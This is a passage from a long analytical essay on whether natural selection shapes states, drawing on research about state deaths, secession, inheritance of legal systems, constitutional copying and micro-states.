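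Levine and Modica also compare the model with history. By their count, a single state ruled China for 72 percent of the years since 221 BC, whereas continental Europe after Rome and the Indian subcontinent had a hegemon only briefly. They attribute the difference to the strength of outsiders. England, protected by the Channel, had about 8 percent of western Europe's population and regularly supported the weaker side in continental wars, while Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's population. But population is a poor guide to outsiders' strength, since the Mongols conquered all of China by 1279. Levine and Modica count the nearly ninety years of Mongol rule as hegemony. Their starting date also leaves out the Warring States period, and starting in 475 BC would lower the figure for China from 72 to 64 percent.

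The model also makes inheritance much easier than it is for real states. A piece of land adopts its new owner's institutions completely and at once, which real conquered territories seldom do. Societies come from a fixed list, and one that has lost all its land stays on the list and can return, so the list keeps supplying variation however many societies lose their land. Lost land may also go to a breakaway group. This group may have the same institutions as the state it leaves, but the model does not require it to resemble that state more than it resembles any other society.

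### How conquest uses up variation

In ancient China, each conquest removed a state and put no new one in its place, so seven states allowed only six eliminations. Dincecco and Wang recount that Qin then imposed one written language, one currency and one set of measures, and standardised the axle lengths of carts. With only one state left, there was no variation among states, so the covariance between trait and fitness in the Price equation had to be zero.

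Survival-only selection of this kind can select the best of the existing institutions but cannot build on them, and with so few states it may not even select the best. Suppose four of the seven states had conscripted peasants, conscription made no difference in war, and each state was equally likely to conquer the rest. Conscription would still have had a four-in-seven chance of becoming universal. Useless institutions can also spread because the winning state had them alongside the ones that won the war.

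The Qin dynasty fell in 206 BC, only 15 years after its victory. The Han dynasty kept much of Qin's government, so the institutions outlasted the state that had spread them. China later broke up and reunited several times, and each break-up created new states for selection to act on. But Levine and Modica list only five such periods of division in more than 2,200 years, some of them very short, which leaves few rounds of selection in which complex institutions could accumulate.

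Europe produced new states more often. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (Turchin and Gavrilets 2009) cites a count of at least 29 independent polities in France by the end of the ninth century and 55 a century later. The French kings then spent centuries reabsorbing them, sometimes one castle at a time.

Noble families also created states by dividing their land among their sons. Abramson illustrates his method with the county of Nassau, which two brothers split in 1255. One half, Nassau-Dillenburg, split into three in 1303. Siegen, one of the three, conquered the other two, in 1328 and 1394.

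Nassau comes closer to meeting the conditions for natural selection than Qin. Its daughter states had a clear parent, and Nassau-Dillenburg seems to have inherited the custom of division along with the land. Families that divided their land were fitter, by a strict count of offspring, than families that left everything to the eldest son. But each heir received less land than his father had, and the new states could fight one another. European dynasties increasingly left everything to the eldest son, and some historians credit this change, more than war, with making states larger.

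Towns were another source of new states. Abramson divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and estimated that doubling a square's urban population added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state. Because small states might also have made towns grow, he used changes in how well the temperature suited wheat to isolate the effect of towns on states. He argues that merchants and craftsmen became rich enough to defy the local lord. The merchant government of a city that became free in this way could differ sharply from the lordship it had left. The city may have resembled other free cities more than its parent state, in which case its independence added variation without passing on the parent's form of government.

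### Which European states survived

Abramson found that small states became more common in Europe, although they should have become rare if war had selected for large ones. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790. The mean area more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for the increase.

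Small states were also more likely to survive. Abramson found that, among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. He found no sign that this relationship changed with the arrival of siege artillery and large professional armies, which, according to many theories, made small states unviable.

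Abramson argues that states with more territory were not necessarily stronger. Before the French Revolution, rulers could hire soldiers, and small commercial states could afford to do so. Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60 percent higher than that of France. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, nearly three times the estimated size of the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War. His results are therefore evidence against selection for territory, but they provide little evidence about selection for military strength. Testing for the latter requires a measure of strength separate from territory, which scholars have for the states that died after 1816.

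Cederman and colleagues combined Abramson's border data with a list of 346 wars between states from 1490 to 1790. They confirmed that large states died more often overall, but found that small states were much more likely to die than large ones in wartime. Large states were more likely to die in peacetime. Many states ended without a war, for example when a marriage or an inheritance united two dynasties. A survival rate that combines wartime and peacetime therefore hides the danger that war posed to small states.

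*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation with a similar division, in which growing neighbours annexed about 70 percent of states, while the largest empires all collapsed from within. The simulation's rules make every farming state prone to internal crisis, so it shows only that such a pattern can arise even if large states are not weak in war.

Cederman and colleagues also measured territorial concentration, the probability that two randomly chosen places in Europe belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. War contributed greatly to this increase, although not everywhere. Prussia grew mainly by war, while France gained slightly more land by peaceful means. These estimates may understate the role of force, because they count land that weak states ceded under threat as a peaceful gain. Even so, the researchers found little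 support for a "Darwinian" process driven only by conquest and absorption.

Abramson and Cederman's team disagree more about what to count than about the facts. Large states did worse than small ones if each state counts once, but better if states are weighted by territory, so selection for size appears only when growth counts as success. The results differ because a few large states took over much of the map while small states multiplied in the Rhineland, the Low Countries and northern Italy.

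Even a state that grows through war may not have better institutions. Cederman and colleagues describe how states can use what they seize in one conquest to fund the next. During the Thirty Years' War, for example, Sweden took so much from occupied parts of Germany that it hardly had to raise taxes at home. Two identical states could end up very different in size if one happened to win its first war, and chance plays a large part in single wars.

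Their statistics do not settle whether lasting differences or early victories mattered more. States that had gained land in war tended to gain more in later wars. Once they allowed for fixed differences between states, they could no longer distinguish this effect from zero, as one would expect if some states had lasting advantages. But when they compared pairs of states and allowed for fixed differences between the pairs, most of the effect remained, which fits the idea that conquest makes further conquest easier. They did not test which institutions, if any, gave the winners their advantage.

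### Whether states become safer with age

Selection by strength should also lower the surviving states' average risk of ending as they grow older. Suppose half of all new states are weak and have a 1 percent chance of ending each year, while the other half are strong and have a 0.2 percent chance. The average risk at the start is 0.6 percent. After 200 years, about 13 percent of the weak states and 67 percent of the strong ones remain. Because most of the survivors are strong, the average risk has fallen to 0.33 percent, even though no individual state's risk has changed.

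Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, found the reverse. They applied methods for studying human ageing to premodern states over five millennia. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) gives the number of states as 324. A state's risk of ending rose steeply during its first two centuries and then levelled off, whereas the risk of dying in humans keeps doubling every six or seven years.

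The rise does not rule out selection. Weak states may well have fallen first while the survivors became more fragile for other reasons, and the levelling off after 200 years could be when the two effects balanced. But any selection for strength was too weak to outweigh whatever made states more vulnerable. The study also covers states that ended for many reasons, including coups and droughts as well as conquest, so it does not isolate the effect of military strength. Timothy Kohler, a co-author, regards such events as triggers whose effect depends on conditions inside the society.

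Ageing also complicates inheritance. Scheffer and colleagues found that new states had a survival advantage that faded over about 200 years. A state that broke away from an old empire might therefore have been less likely to collapse than the empire, even if it kept the same laws and officials. That difference would have come from age, and selection could not have preserved it, because the new state would lose its advantage as it grew old.

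## State deaths since 1816 and whether weakness explains them

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that when some states do well, others will copy them or "fall by the wayside". He expected competition to make the survivors alike. To show how seldom states die, he compared six states (the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda) with five companies (Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and Massey-Ferguson), and bet that the states were more likely to exist in a hundred years. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and another manufacturer bought Massey-Ferguson in 1994.

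### The theory of firms behind Waltz's claim

Waltz took the idea of selection from economists, who used it to predict how firms behave without knowing what their managers intend. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the American economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued that firms cannot foresee which decision would bring the most profit, but the market still selects among them because those that make losses disappear. Suppose wages rise and no employer adjusts his workforce. Firms that already used little labour now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour, although no individual firm has changed how much it uses.

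States could become stronger on average in the same way, even if no ruler learned anything. But the political scientist Jason Sharman notes that more than one firm in ten dies each year, compared with fewer than one state in a thousand. At those rates, half of all firms would disappear within seven years, but it would take almost 700 years for half of all states to disappear. Waltz later answered that powers still rise and fall, but that changes how much influence states have, not which states exist.

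Alchian also warned against treating long survival as proof of merit. He borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the loser of the first toss draws level. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if players left the game to their heirs. Judging whether luck explains a state's survival therefore requires knowing how many states there were at the start and what risks they faced.

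The firms in Alchian's model also copy one another, and he called imitation the economic counterpart of heredity. Waltz likewise allows for both copying and death, so the similarity of present-day states is no evidence that competition killed off the weak ones. To show that it did, we need to know which states died and why.

### How many states have died

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, was the first to study the question systematically. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, also define state death by the loss of foreign policy. By this standard, a state can die while most of its institutions survive. Lübeck gave up its independent foreign policy when it joined Prussia's federation in the 1860s, but it kept its own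 senate and taxes for decades.

Other definitions of state death give different results. Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) looks at who controls a populated territory, whether or not other governments recognise them, and counts Somalia in 1991 and Iraq in 2003 as state deaths. *States under Stress* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) stresses that Iraq, like Lebanon and Syria, neither broke up for good nor lost its territory to its neighbours. Some of Iraq's institutions kept working, and its inhabitants still treated the existing state as their point of reference.

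Even scholars who use similar definitions disagree about how many states have died. Sharman cites a figure of 50 states conquered since 1816, out of 206, but only 15 of them permanently. The other 35 regained their independence, as Norway and the Netherlands did in 1945 after five years of German occupation. David Lake and Angela O'Mahony count 29 deaths, which is about what one would expect if they left out temporary occupations but included peaceful mergers and break-ups, such as Czechoslovakia's in 1992.

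All these totals are too low for the nineteenth century, because the usual list of states leaves out most of those that existed then. The list comes from the Correlates of War project, an American collection of data on wars since 1816. To qualify in that period, a state needed diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011*, object that this rule excludes entire regions. For 1820, the usual list has 23 states, all in Europe and the Americas, while Butcher and Griffiths now count about 219, according to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*.

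*Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020) describes the current version of their data, which has 482 entries for 1816 to 2016. To be included, a state must have at least 10,000 people, its own government and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant powers. A state that dies and returns can appear more than once, as the Balinese kingdom of Gianyar does three times. Since about 195 states exist today, about 285 of the entries must have ended.

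The table converts these counts into rates. The first three rows assume an average of 80 states over two centuries, which is roughly the average on the usual list. The fourth relies on the longer list never having many more than 219 states at one time.

| Deaths counted | Number | Deaths per 1,000 states per year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent conquests | 15 | 0.9 |
| Lake and O'Mahony's count | 29 | 1.8 |
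| All conquests | 50 | 3.1 |
| All endings on the longer list | about 285 | more than 6 |

Sharman's rate of less than one in a thousand therefore fits permanent conquests of recognised states. On the longer list, states died almost as fast as Mae Enga clans, 18 percent of which disappeared in a generation, or about 8 per thousand a year.

The deaths also clustered in time. Of the 120 state entries that Butcher and Griffiths added in 2020, 62 end before 1880, 56 between 1880 and 1914, and two after 1914. Many of the later ones were kingdoms in Africa or sultanates in what is now Indonesia that fell to European empires. Others ended together by agreement. Nine small German states ended on 18 August 1866, the day they allied themselves with Prussia, and four Māori polities ended on the day in 1835 when chiefs declared a united New Zealand.

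### What made states more likely to die

Fazal used event history analysis, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive. The method estimates the risk that a state will die in a given year if it has lasted until then. It includes states that are still alive, which a comparison of how long dead states lasted would leave out. France, for example, adds a year of survival to the data for every year it exists, even though nobody knows when it will end. The method let Fazal examine how the risk varied with a state's power, alliances and location, and whether it changed after 1945.

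Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Fazal argues that each rival fears the other will seize the buffer and gain strength and a better position from which to attack. Both might prefer to leave it independent, but neither can convincingly promise to do so, so each has a reason to seize it first.

This danger comes from a state's surroundings rather than its institutions. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland between 1772 and 1795. Poland returned in 1918 with a new constitution, but Germany and the Soviet Union conquered it in 1939. A safe location can't spread through the population of states as a good tax system might, because a state can't pass on its distance from rival powers to successors elsewhere.

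Fazal found only a tenuous relationship between power and survival. This is a problem for Waltz's argument, but 50 conquests are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose half of all states are weak, half are strong, and the weak are 50 percent more likely to be conquered. We would then expect 30 of the 50 conquered states to be weak. To reject equal risk by the usual statistical standard, we would need at least 33, which would happen only 24 percent of the time. If the weak were three times as likely to be conquered, we would detect the difference about 94 percent of the time. Fazal's finding is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect of weakness than against a small one.

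The choice of states to study may also hide an effect of weakness. A study that includes only states Europeans recognised leaves out many of the weakest states relative to the European empires, and these died in large numbers. The sociologist David Strang found that polities outside Europe were much less likely to lose their independence if European states recognised them as sovereign. Recognition may have protected them, but Europeans may also have been more willing to recognise states that were hard to conquer, such as Japan.

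Lemke's data include many unrecognised polities, and he still finds no relationship between strength and state death. He also finds that states that win conflicts do not last longer. However, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch notes in a review of the book that defeat increases the risk of death. These findings can both be true if a victory leaves a state no safer than it would have been at peace. Lemke also counts as state deaths some cases in which rebels who held territory took over the government, which a foreign ministry would call a change of regime.

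The states that died in the nineteenth century differed from the survivors in how they were governed. Butcher and Griffiths distinguish "billiard balls", which are centralised states with clear borders, from "bull's-eyes", where the ruler's authority fades with distance from the capital and may overlap with a neighbour's. Most nineteenth-century states outside Europe and East Asia were bull's-eyes, but nearly all states today are billiard balls. If the bull's-eyes died because of their form of government, their deaths would be the best modern example of selection among states.

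Griffiths (2025) gives a reason to doubt that. He and Butcher found that war and trade sometimes led states in West Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia to centralise a little, but more often broke them up. They attribute this to the difficulty of moving people, goods and ideas, which made central government expensive. On the coast of northern Sumatra, for instance, pepper made local rulers rich enough to defy the Sultan of Aceh, and it helped Deli and Asahan break away from Siak. Both had lost their independence by 1865. Poor transport could thus explain both why a state was decentralised and why it could not raise a large army. If so, the bull's-eye form may have disappeared without having made those states vulnerable. Korea was already centralised when Japan annexed it in 1910.

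Conquest has almost stopped since 1945, even though states differ enormously in power. Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), credits a norm against conquest that the United States supported and enforced. She warns that violent deaths could become common again if American power or preferences changed. The timing fits her explanation, but it also fits others, such as the spread of nuclear weapons. Gleditsch reports that death rates after 1945 fell more for unrecognised polities than for sovereign states, although one might expect a norm of sovereignty to protect recognised states most. If Fazal is right, weak states survive because powerful ones chose to stop conquering them, and as long as that choice holds, weakness has little effect on fitness and even micro-states with no army can last.

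### Whether survival alone counts as natural selection

Suppose, though, that weak states did die more often. The result would still not be natural selection by Godfrey-Smith's definition, which excludes pure culling.

Eugene Earnshaw-Whyte argues in *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (2022) that the standard account confuses three senses of "fitness" and that selection does not require heredity. He would replace that account with one in which several distinct mechanisms interact. On this view, conquest could select among states even if they passed nothing on, and inheritance would affect the outcome of that selection.

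Bourrat used simulations in 2014 to reach a similar conclusion, that reproduction and heredity can be products of natural selection and so cannot be conditions for it. In the simplest simulations, members of a population neither reproduce nor inherit anything. They differ only in how long they tend to last, and the durable ones become more common as the others disappear. He then let members change at random during their lives. Some changes made them able to reproduce, and reproduction and heredity eventually spread.

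In the same year, the biologist W. Ford Doolittle defended the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the Earth habitable. Critics had objected that natural selection could not have produced such a system, because there is only one biosphere and it has no offspring. Doolittle replied that selection can work through survival alone. If life began on many planets, it would have lasted longest where it happened to stabilise the climate, so surviving life would tend to be the stabilising kind. A system that lasts also has more time to acquire other features that help it last.

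The dispute is partly about the word "selection", since all sides agree that unequal death rates can change a population. For states, the more important questions are how much change this sorting can produce and what kind of institutions it can explain.

### How far sorting by death can go

Suppose there are 200 states that never change, divide or get restored after they die. Each year, half of them have a 0.5 in 1,000 chance of dying and the other half have a 1.5 in 1,000 chance. The average, 1 in 1,000, is close to the rate for permanent conquests. The threefold difference is a generous assumption about the strength of selection, because a difference that large between weak and strong states would probably have shown up in the record since 1816.

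After a century, the expected number of survivors is 95.1 among the hardier states and 86.1 among the others. The hardier states' share has risen from 50 percent to 52.5 percent (95.1 / 181.2). In the Price equation, fitness (w) is 1 for a state that survives and 0 for a state that dies. No survivor has changed, so the term for change within lineages is zero and the covariance term accounts for the whole 2.5-point rise.

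| Years | Hardier states left | Other states left | Hardier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 100 | 95 | 86 | 52.5% |
| 500 | 78 | 47 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 61 | 22 | 73% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 1 | 95% |

Chance also affects the result, because only about 19 states die in the first century. The standard deviation of the hardier states' share is a little over one percentage point, and their share would fail to rise in about 2 percent of such centuries. This assumes that each state dies independently of the others, but the nine German states that died in August 1866 did not. If states of the same kind always died in groups of nine, the standard deviation would be about three times as large, roughly 3.5 points, which is more than the 2.5 points that selection is expected to add.

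Deliberate reform could easily produce a change of this size. If no state died during the hundred years, but five of the 100 less hardy states adopted whatever made the others hardy, the hardier share would also rise from 50 to 52.5 percent.

Alchian noted that the market can select only from actions that firms have tried, even if others would have been better. Sorting states by death has the same limit. Suppose a strong state needs ten institutions, and each of 200 states independently has a 50 percent chance of having each one. The chance that at least one state has all ten is about 18 percent. If none does, the deaths of weaker states will never produce one.

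Reproduction can drive cumulative adaptation by multiplying the states that already have most of the institutions. A state with nine of the ten institutions and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of adding the last would take 1,000 years on average to add it. If it had 50 successors with the same nine institutions, one of them would add the tenth after about 20 years on average. Deaths alone can only reduce the number of states with nine institutions.

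Bourrat's simulations escape this limit because their members can change while they are alive. States can too, since governments reform their institutions and copy those of others. But reform is usually much faster than death, so deaths have little influence over which reforms last. Suppose that in the example above, 1 percent of the states of each kind switch to the other kind every year, for reasons unrelated to survival. Selection still favours the hardier kind, but the switching counteracts it, so the hardier kind's share would settle at about 51 percent.

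## New states since 1945 and what they inherited

New states can add copies of an institution, while state deaths can only affect which existing copies remain. Births have far outnumbered deaths in recent decades. Fazal and Griffiths (2014), in *Membership Has Its Privileges*, count 64 states in 1945 and nearly 200 in 2014. Griffiths (2016), in *The State of Secession in International Politics*, counts 131 births since 1945. With an average of about 130 states over the period, that is 14 births per thousand states a year, a higher rate than that at which Mae Enga clans died out.

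The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193. Two of the founders, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, no longer exist, so 144 of the current members joined later. The table sorts these 144 using the United Nations (2022) list of admission dates.

| Origin | Members |
|---|---|
| Former colonies, protectorates and trust territories | 91 |
| Successors of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia | 19 |
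| Breakaways from other states | 6 |
| Others, mostly older states that joined late, such as Sweden | 28 |

Some of these cases are arguable. The six breakaways are Singapore, Bangladesh, Eritrea, Timor-Leste, Montenegro and South Sudan, but Timor-Leste had been a Portuguese colony before Indonesia seized it. The table also leaves out India and the Philippines, which were founding members of the UN before they became independent.

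By 2000, three federations had split into 22 countries, according to McGraw-Hill's *Sovereign States*. Fifteen came from the Soviet Union, five from Yugoslavia and two from Czechoslovakia. Only 19 of them had to join the United Nations, because Ukraine and Belarus had been members since 1945 and Russia took over the Soviet seat.

Lawyers disagree about how to classify such cases. *GGO states codebook* (Hollway 2025) calls a case secession if the old state continues and dissolution if it ceases to exist. It treats Russia as a continuation of the Soviet Union but does not treat Serbia as a continuation of Yugoslavia. The choice affects the number of state deaths but not the number of successors a parent leaves, so the Soviet Union has 15 whether Russia is counted as the old state or a new one.

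### Why births need permission

A new state needs other governments to recognise it, whereas a New Guinea clan could split when its members quarrelled. Griffiths (2017), in *Who Counts?*, compares the existing states to a club and secessionist movements to applicants. During decolonisation, the existing states recognised the top-level administrative units of overseas empires and turned away most other applicants. Buganda, for example, had been an independent kingdom in the nineteenth century, but Britain refused it independence in 1960. Two years later, Britain granted independence to Uganda, the larger colony that contained Buganda.

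Governments usually resist secession because they fear that other regions will follow. Griffiths argues that a government will let a region go if it can present that region as a special case. Britain was prepared to let Scotland leave because it did not expect secession to spread through England, whereas Spain could not be sure that the Basque Country would stay if Catalonia left.

The same fear helped keep Bougainville, a group of islands with about 380,000 people, inside Papua New Guinea. More than 97 percent of its voters chose independence in a 2019 referendum, but the national parliament rejected the result by 81 votes to 25 on 2 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *PNG rejects independence for Bougainville region* cites concern about other restive regions and the islands' minerals. No state has joined the United Nations since South Sudan in 2011.

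A state's fitness thus depends partly on the legal rank of its provinces and on the deliberate choices of other governments. Those choices also affect how many regions try to leave. Fazal and Griffiths counted 403 secessionist movements between 1816 and 2011 that had a flag, declared independence, and met minimum standards of size and duration. On average, fewer than nine were active each year before 1945, compared with 51 afterwards. They attribute much of the increase to the benefits that came with statehood, such as loans from the International Monetary Fund and some protection from conquest. Fazal credits that protection for the fall in state deaths.

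### What a new state takes from its parent

Roeder argues in *Where Nation-States Come From* that almost every successful new nation-state was previously a "segment-state", a jurisdiction with its own territory and people inside a larger state. The new state therefore started with borders, a capital, courts and officials, and kept most of them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Self-Determination Shaped Modern World* points out that colonial borders seldom followed national or economic divisions. Most former colonies kept those borders anyway.

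Some laws have lasted through two rounds of reproduction. The colonial government of India enacted a penal code in 1860. Pakistan kept the code when it separated from India in 1947, and Bangladesh kept it when it separated from Pakistan in 1971. India replaced it only in 2024. Bangladesh's criminal law resembles Pakistan's more than Indonesia's because of descent, as inheritance requires.

Britain was less clearly the parent. England has never had a criminal code, so India inherited its code from the colonial government that had ruled the same territory. Colonies also had governors with sweeping powers, while Britain had an elected parliament. In such cases, a colony kept its own institutions after independence, and the imperial state's institutions may not have reproduced at all.

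The fifteen Soviet successor states show how much inheritance varies from trait to trait. Their railways still mostly use the broad Soviet gauge, because relaying thousands of kilometres of track is expensive. Their governments changed much faster. All had shared a ruling party and a planned economy, but Estonia soon became a parliamentary democracy and later joined the European Union, while Turkmenistan's last Soviet-era leader ruled as a dictator until he died in 2006.

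Estonians could draw on their own interwar republic and on the example of Finland. For a new state with such alternatives, the parent state is only one source among several. The Soviet successor states may still resemble one another more, on average, than they resemble other states, but showing that this comes from descent would require controlling for their location and for what they copied later.

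### How many parents a constitution has

Researchers can measure copying in constitutions because many of the texts survive. *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions* (Rockmore, Fang and colleagues, 2017) analysed 591 of them, beginning with the American constitution of 1789. The study cut each text into blocks of about 500 words, ignored word order, and used a computer to find 100 "topics", groups of words that tend to occur together. One topic gives high weight to "people", "socialist", "country" and "revolution". An expert in constitutional law named the topics.

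When a topic is prominent in two constitutions, the later one's drafters may have borrowed it from the earlier one. But many such pairs are coincidences or reflect a shared source. Rockmore and colleagues therefore estimated which network of links between constitutions would make the observed spread of all the topics most probable. In this network, the average constitution has 8.8 parents, the earlier constitutions linked to it, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A constitution and its parents are usually close in time and often from the same part of the world.

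The number of offspring varies much more, with a standard deviation of about 6 in the best-fitting curve. Most constitutions have fewer than ten. The American constitution has 20, and Paraguay's 1813 constitution has 70, spread over 200 years. But the leading topic in the Paraguayan text is generic legal vocabulary, and Rockmore and colleagues regard the text's influence as more formal than substantive.

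Such uneven numbers can arise even if no constitution is better than any other. The distribution fits a process in which each constitution gains new imitators in proportion to the number it already has. An early lead then tends to grow, and older constitutions have had more time to build one. In the simplest version of this process, every constitution starts with the same prospects, and those that get ahead do so by chance.

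The links are uncertain. Rockmore and colleagues stress that they measured similarity of theme and have not shown how influence spread. Their network gives Switzerland's 1848 constitution two parents, Liberia's of 1847 and El Salvador's of 1843, but they suggest that the three texts are linked only because they are close in time. Historians usually trace the two chambers of the Swiss parliament to the American Congress. Rockmore and colleagues also drew a family tree in which each constitution has one parent, the most similar earlier text. They defined the tree that way, so it is not evidence that constitutions really have single parents. The figure of 8.8 could change with the method, but drafters clearly borrow from many countries.

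Constitutions, whatever their sources, seldom last long enough for slow selection among states to act on them. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half survive for more than 19 years. If the risk of replacement were constant, about 36 in every thousand would be replaced each year, which is 40 times the rate at which states have permanently lost their independence through conquest since 1816. At that rate, about 3 percent of constitutions would last a century.

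Constitutions have had even shorter lives in regions with many former colonies. *Well Constituted Constitutions* (University of Illinois, 2007) reported early results from the same project, with average lifespans of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) found that wars and other crises make replacement more likely. War may therefore change constitutions far more often than it eliminates states.

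### What copying does to selection

A state that copies many others resembles each of them only slightly. Suppose a new state sets its tax rate at the average of the rates in nine other states, chosen at random. If one of the nine has a rate 9 points above the average for all states and the other eight are average, the new state's rate will be 1 point above average. If many new states set their rates this way, their rates will vary about a ninth as much, measured by variance, as those of the states they copied. If a second round of states then copied the new ones in the same way, little more than 1 percent of the original variance would remain.

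The Scottish engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar objection to Darwin in 1867, when many people believed that offspring blended the traits of their parents. He argued that a useful new trait would be diluted before selection could spread it. The later discovery that genes pass from parent to offspring whole answered his objection.

Many institutions also pass whole from one state to another. A country either has a constitutional court or does not, and the drafters of its constitution may take the court from Germany, the presidency from France and the bill of rights from Canada. Combining institutions this way preserves variation in each one, so selection among practices can continue, but it weakens selection among states. If Germany prospered and left many successors, its constitutional court might spread with them, but a state that took one provision from Germany would not be especially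 likely to resemble it in other ways.

Copying by existing states can also remove the differences that selection acts on. In the earlier example of 200 states, half hardier than the rest, selection at first added about 2.5 percentage points per century to the hardier states' share. Suppose that each year 2 percent of the less hardy states copy whatever protects the others. After a century, about 93 percent of states have the protection. Selection then adds only about 0.6 points per century, because so few unprotected states remain.

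The result is different if states copy only others in their own region or alliance. Communist governments copied one another's constitutions during the Cold War, which made them more alike but kept them distinct from Western governments. Such copying can preserve variation between blocs, much as conformity can preserve differences between clans despite migration. Selection would then have to act on the blocs, which have always been few.

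### Whether fitter states left more offspring

Measuring a state's reproductive success by counting its successors favours states that break up. The United Kingdom has left about 50 since 1945, including itself and the colonies it released. The Soviet Union left 15 and Portugal six. Switzerland left only itself, although it was richer than Portugal and outlasted the Soviet Union.

One could reply that Britain had so many colonies to release because its navy and finances had let it take them. Over several centuries, conquest and break-up could be two stages of one process of reproduction, like a droplet that grows and then divides. British power would then help explain why English is an official language in Nigeria, Jamaica and Singapore, and why courts in all three use the common law, a legal system that relies heavily on earlier judgments.

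The inheritance of legal systems by former colonies is the best case for natural selection among states since 1945. Suppose one of ten states has the common law and releases ten colonies, all of which keep it, while the other nine states stay as they are. The share of states with the common law rises from 10 percent to 55 percent, or 11 of 20. The covariance term of the Price equation accounts for the whole 45-point rise, because no lineage has changed its legal system. Inheritance does not need to be perfect, since the share would still have risen to 45 percent if two of the former colonies had adopted another system.

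The argument is weakest on what caused the unequal reproduction. The common law may have spread simply because Britain also had a large navy. The French and Portuguese empires spread other legal systems in the same way. Showing selection for the common law would require evidence that it helped Britain acquire colonies, for example by making lenders more willing to finance its wars.

New states can also fail to inherit the trait that led to their creation. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia were all federations of national republics, and those republics supplied borders and governments for the new states. Federations therefore reproduced at a high rate. But of the 22 countries that had replaced them by 2000, only Russia, the remaining Yugoslavia and Bosnia, with its two largely self-governing parts, had a federal structure. The other 19 were unitary, so the number of federations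 in this group was still three. The covariance part favoured federations, but change within lineages cancelled the advantage.

Most of the new states have not produced new states themselves. Pakistan, Malaysia and Sudan are among the few that have, so there has been little more than one round of reproduction since 1945. That is enough to change how common a legal system is, but far too little for cumulative adaptation.

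### Survival without an army

Many of the new states could not survive a serious attack. Nauru, an island in the Pacific, has about 12,000 people and no army. Jason Sharman did fieldwork there, in the Seychelles and in the Caribbean state of St Kitts and Nevis. He found that these states survive without the means to defend themselves, yet copy the standard form of a state, with its cabinet, ministries and diplomats. If military competition had forced this form on them, they should also have needed armies to match.

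In 1981, fewer than 50 mercenaries flew into the Seychelles to overthrow the government. They failed, but if they had succeeded, the Seychelles would have had a new president and remained a separate state. In *Sovereignty at the Extremes* (2016), Sharman argues that micro-states show that the international system is permissive, which makes it easier for states to multiply and survive.

Copying the standard form can still bring advantages. St Kitts and Nevis has sold citizenship to foreign investors since 1984, and a passport is worth buying only if other governments accept it. The form may also help a territory gain admission, which would be a kind of selection, although existing governments decide whom to admit. Effective government does not guarantee admission. Somaliland has governed itself since 1991, with an army, a currency and elections, and claims the borders of the former British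 colony there, but it has no seat at the United Nations, unlike Nauru, which has had one since 1999.

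## Sweden and Prussia: success measured by influence instead of offspring

A count of successors ranks the Soviet Union above Switzerland, and a count of survivors ranks Nauru level with the United States. Neither ranking is much use to a theory about great powers, so Waltz looked at their rise and fall instead. *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, by the American political scientist Robert Keohane, opens a 1986 collection of essays in which several critics attacked Waltz's theory and Waltz replied. Keohane, one of the critics, doubted that selection could work when so few states die. Waltz answered that bankruptcies are also rare in an oligopoly, a market with only a few large firms, yet the firms' fortunes rise and fall, and the market still rewards some ways of doing business and penalises others. Great powers likewise come and go while almost every state survives. He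 conceded that selection works less well in an oligopoly than among many small firms, so a theory of the market alone predicts less.

Matthew Rendall developed this reply into a full theory in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (2022). He wanted to explain why great powers such as Napoleon's France, Hitler's Germany and Putin's Russia take risks that a state concerned with its own safety would avoid. He points out that countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea survive, but that it is hard to survive as a great power. Competition may therefore favour whatever helps a state become and remain a great power, even if it makes the state less safe.

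### Fitness as expected influence

Rendall thinks Waltz's reply implicitly changed the meaning of fitness from a tendency to survive to a tendency to rise to the top and stay there. Rendall makes the change explicit by defining a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. The importance of a trait then depends on the size of the states that have it as well as their number. Corner shops outnumber Walmarts, and more states resemble Romania than Russia, but large firms and large states do more to shape the market and world politics.

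He measured success by influence instead of power because states do not always use the power they have. The United States had far more power than influence between the world wars. States can also have influence they never intended, as he thinks the United States has had in the Middle East in recent decades.

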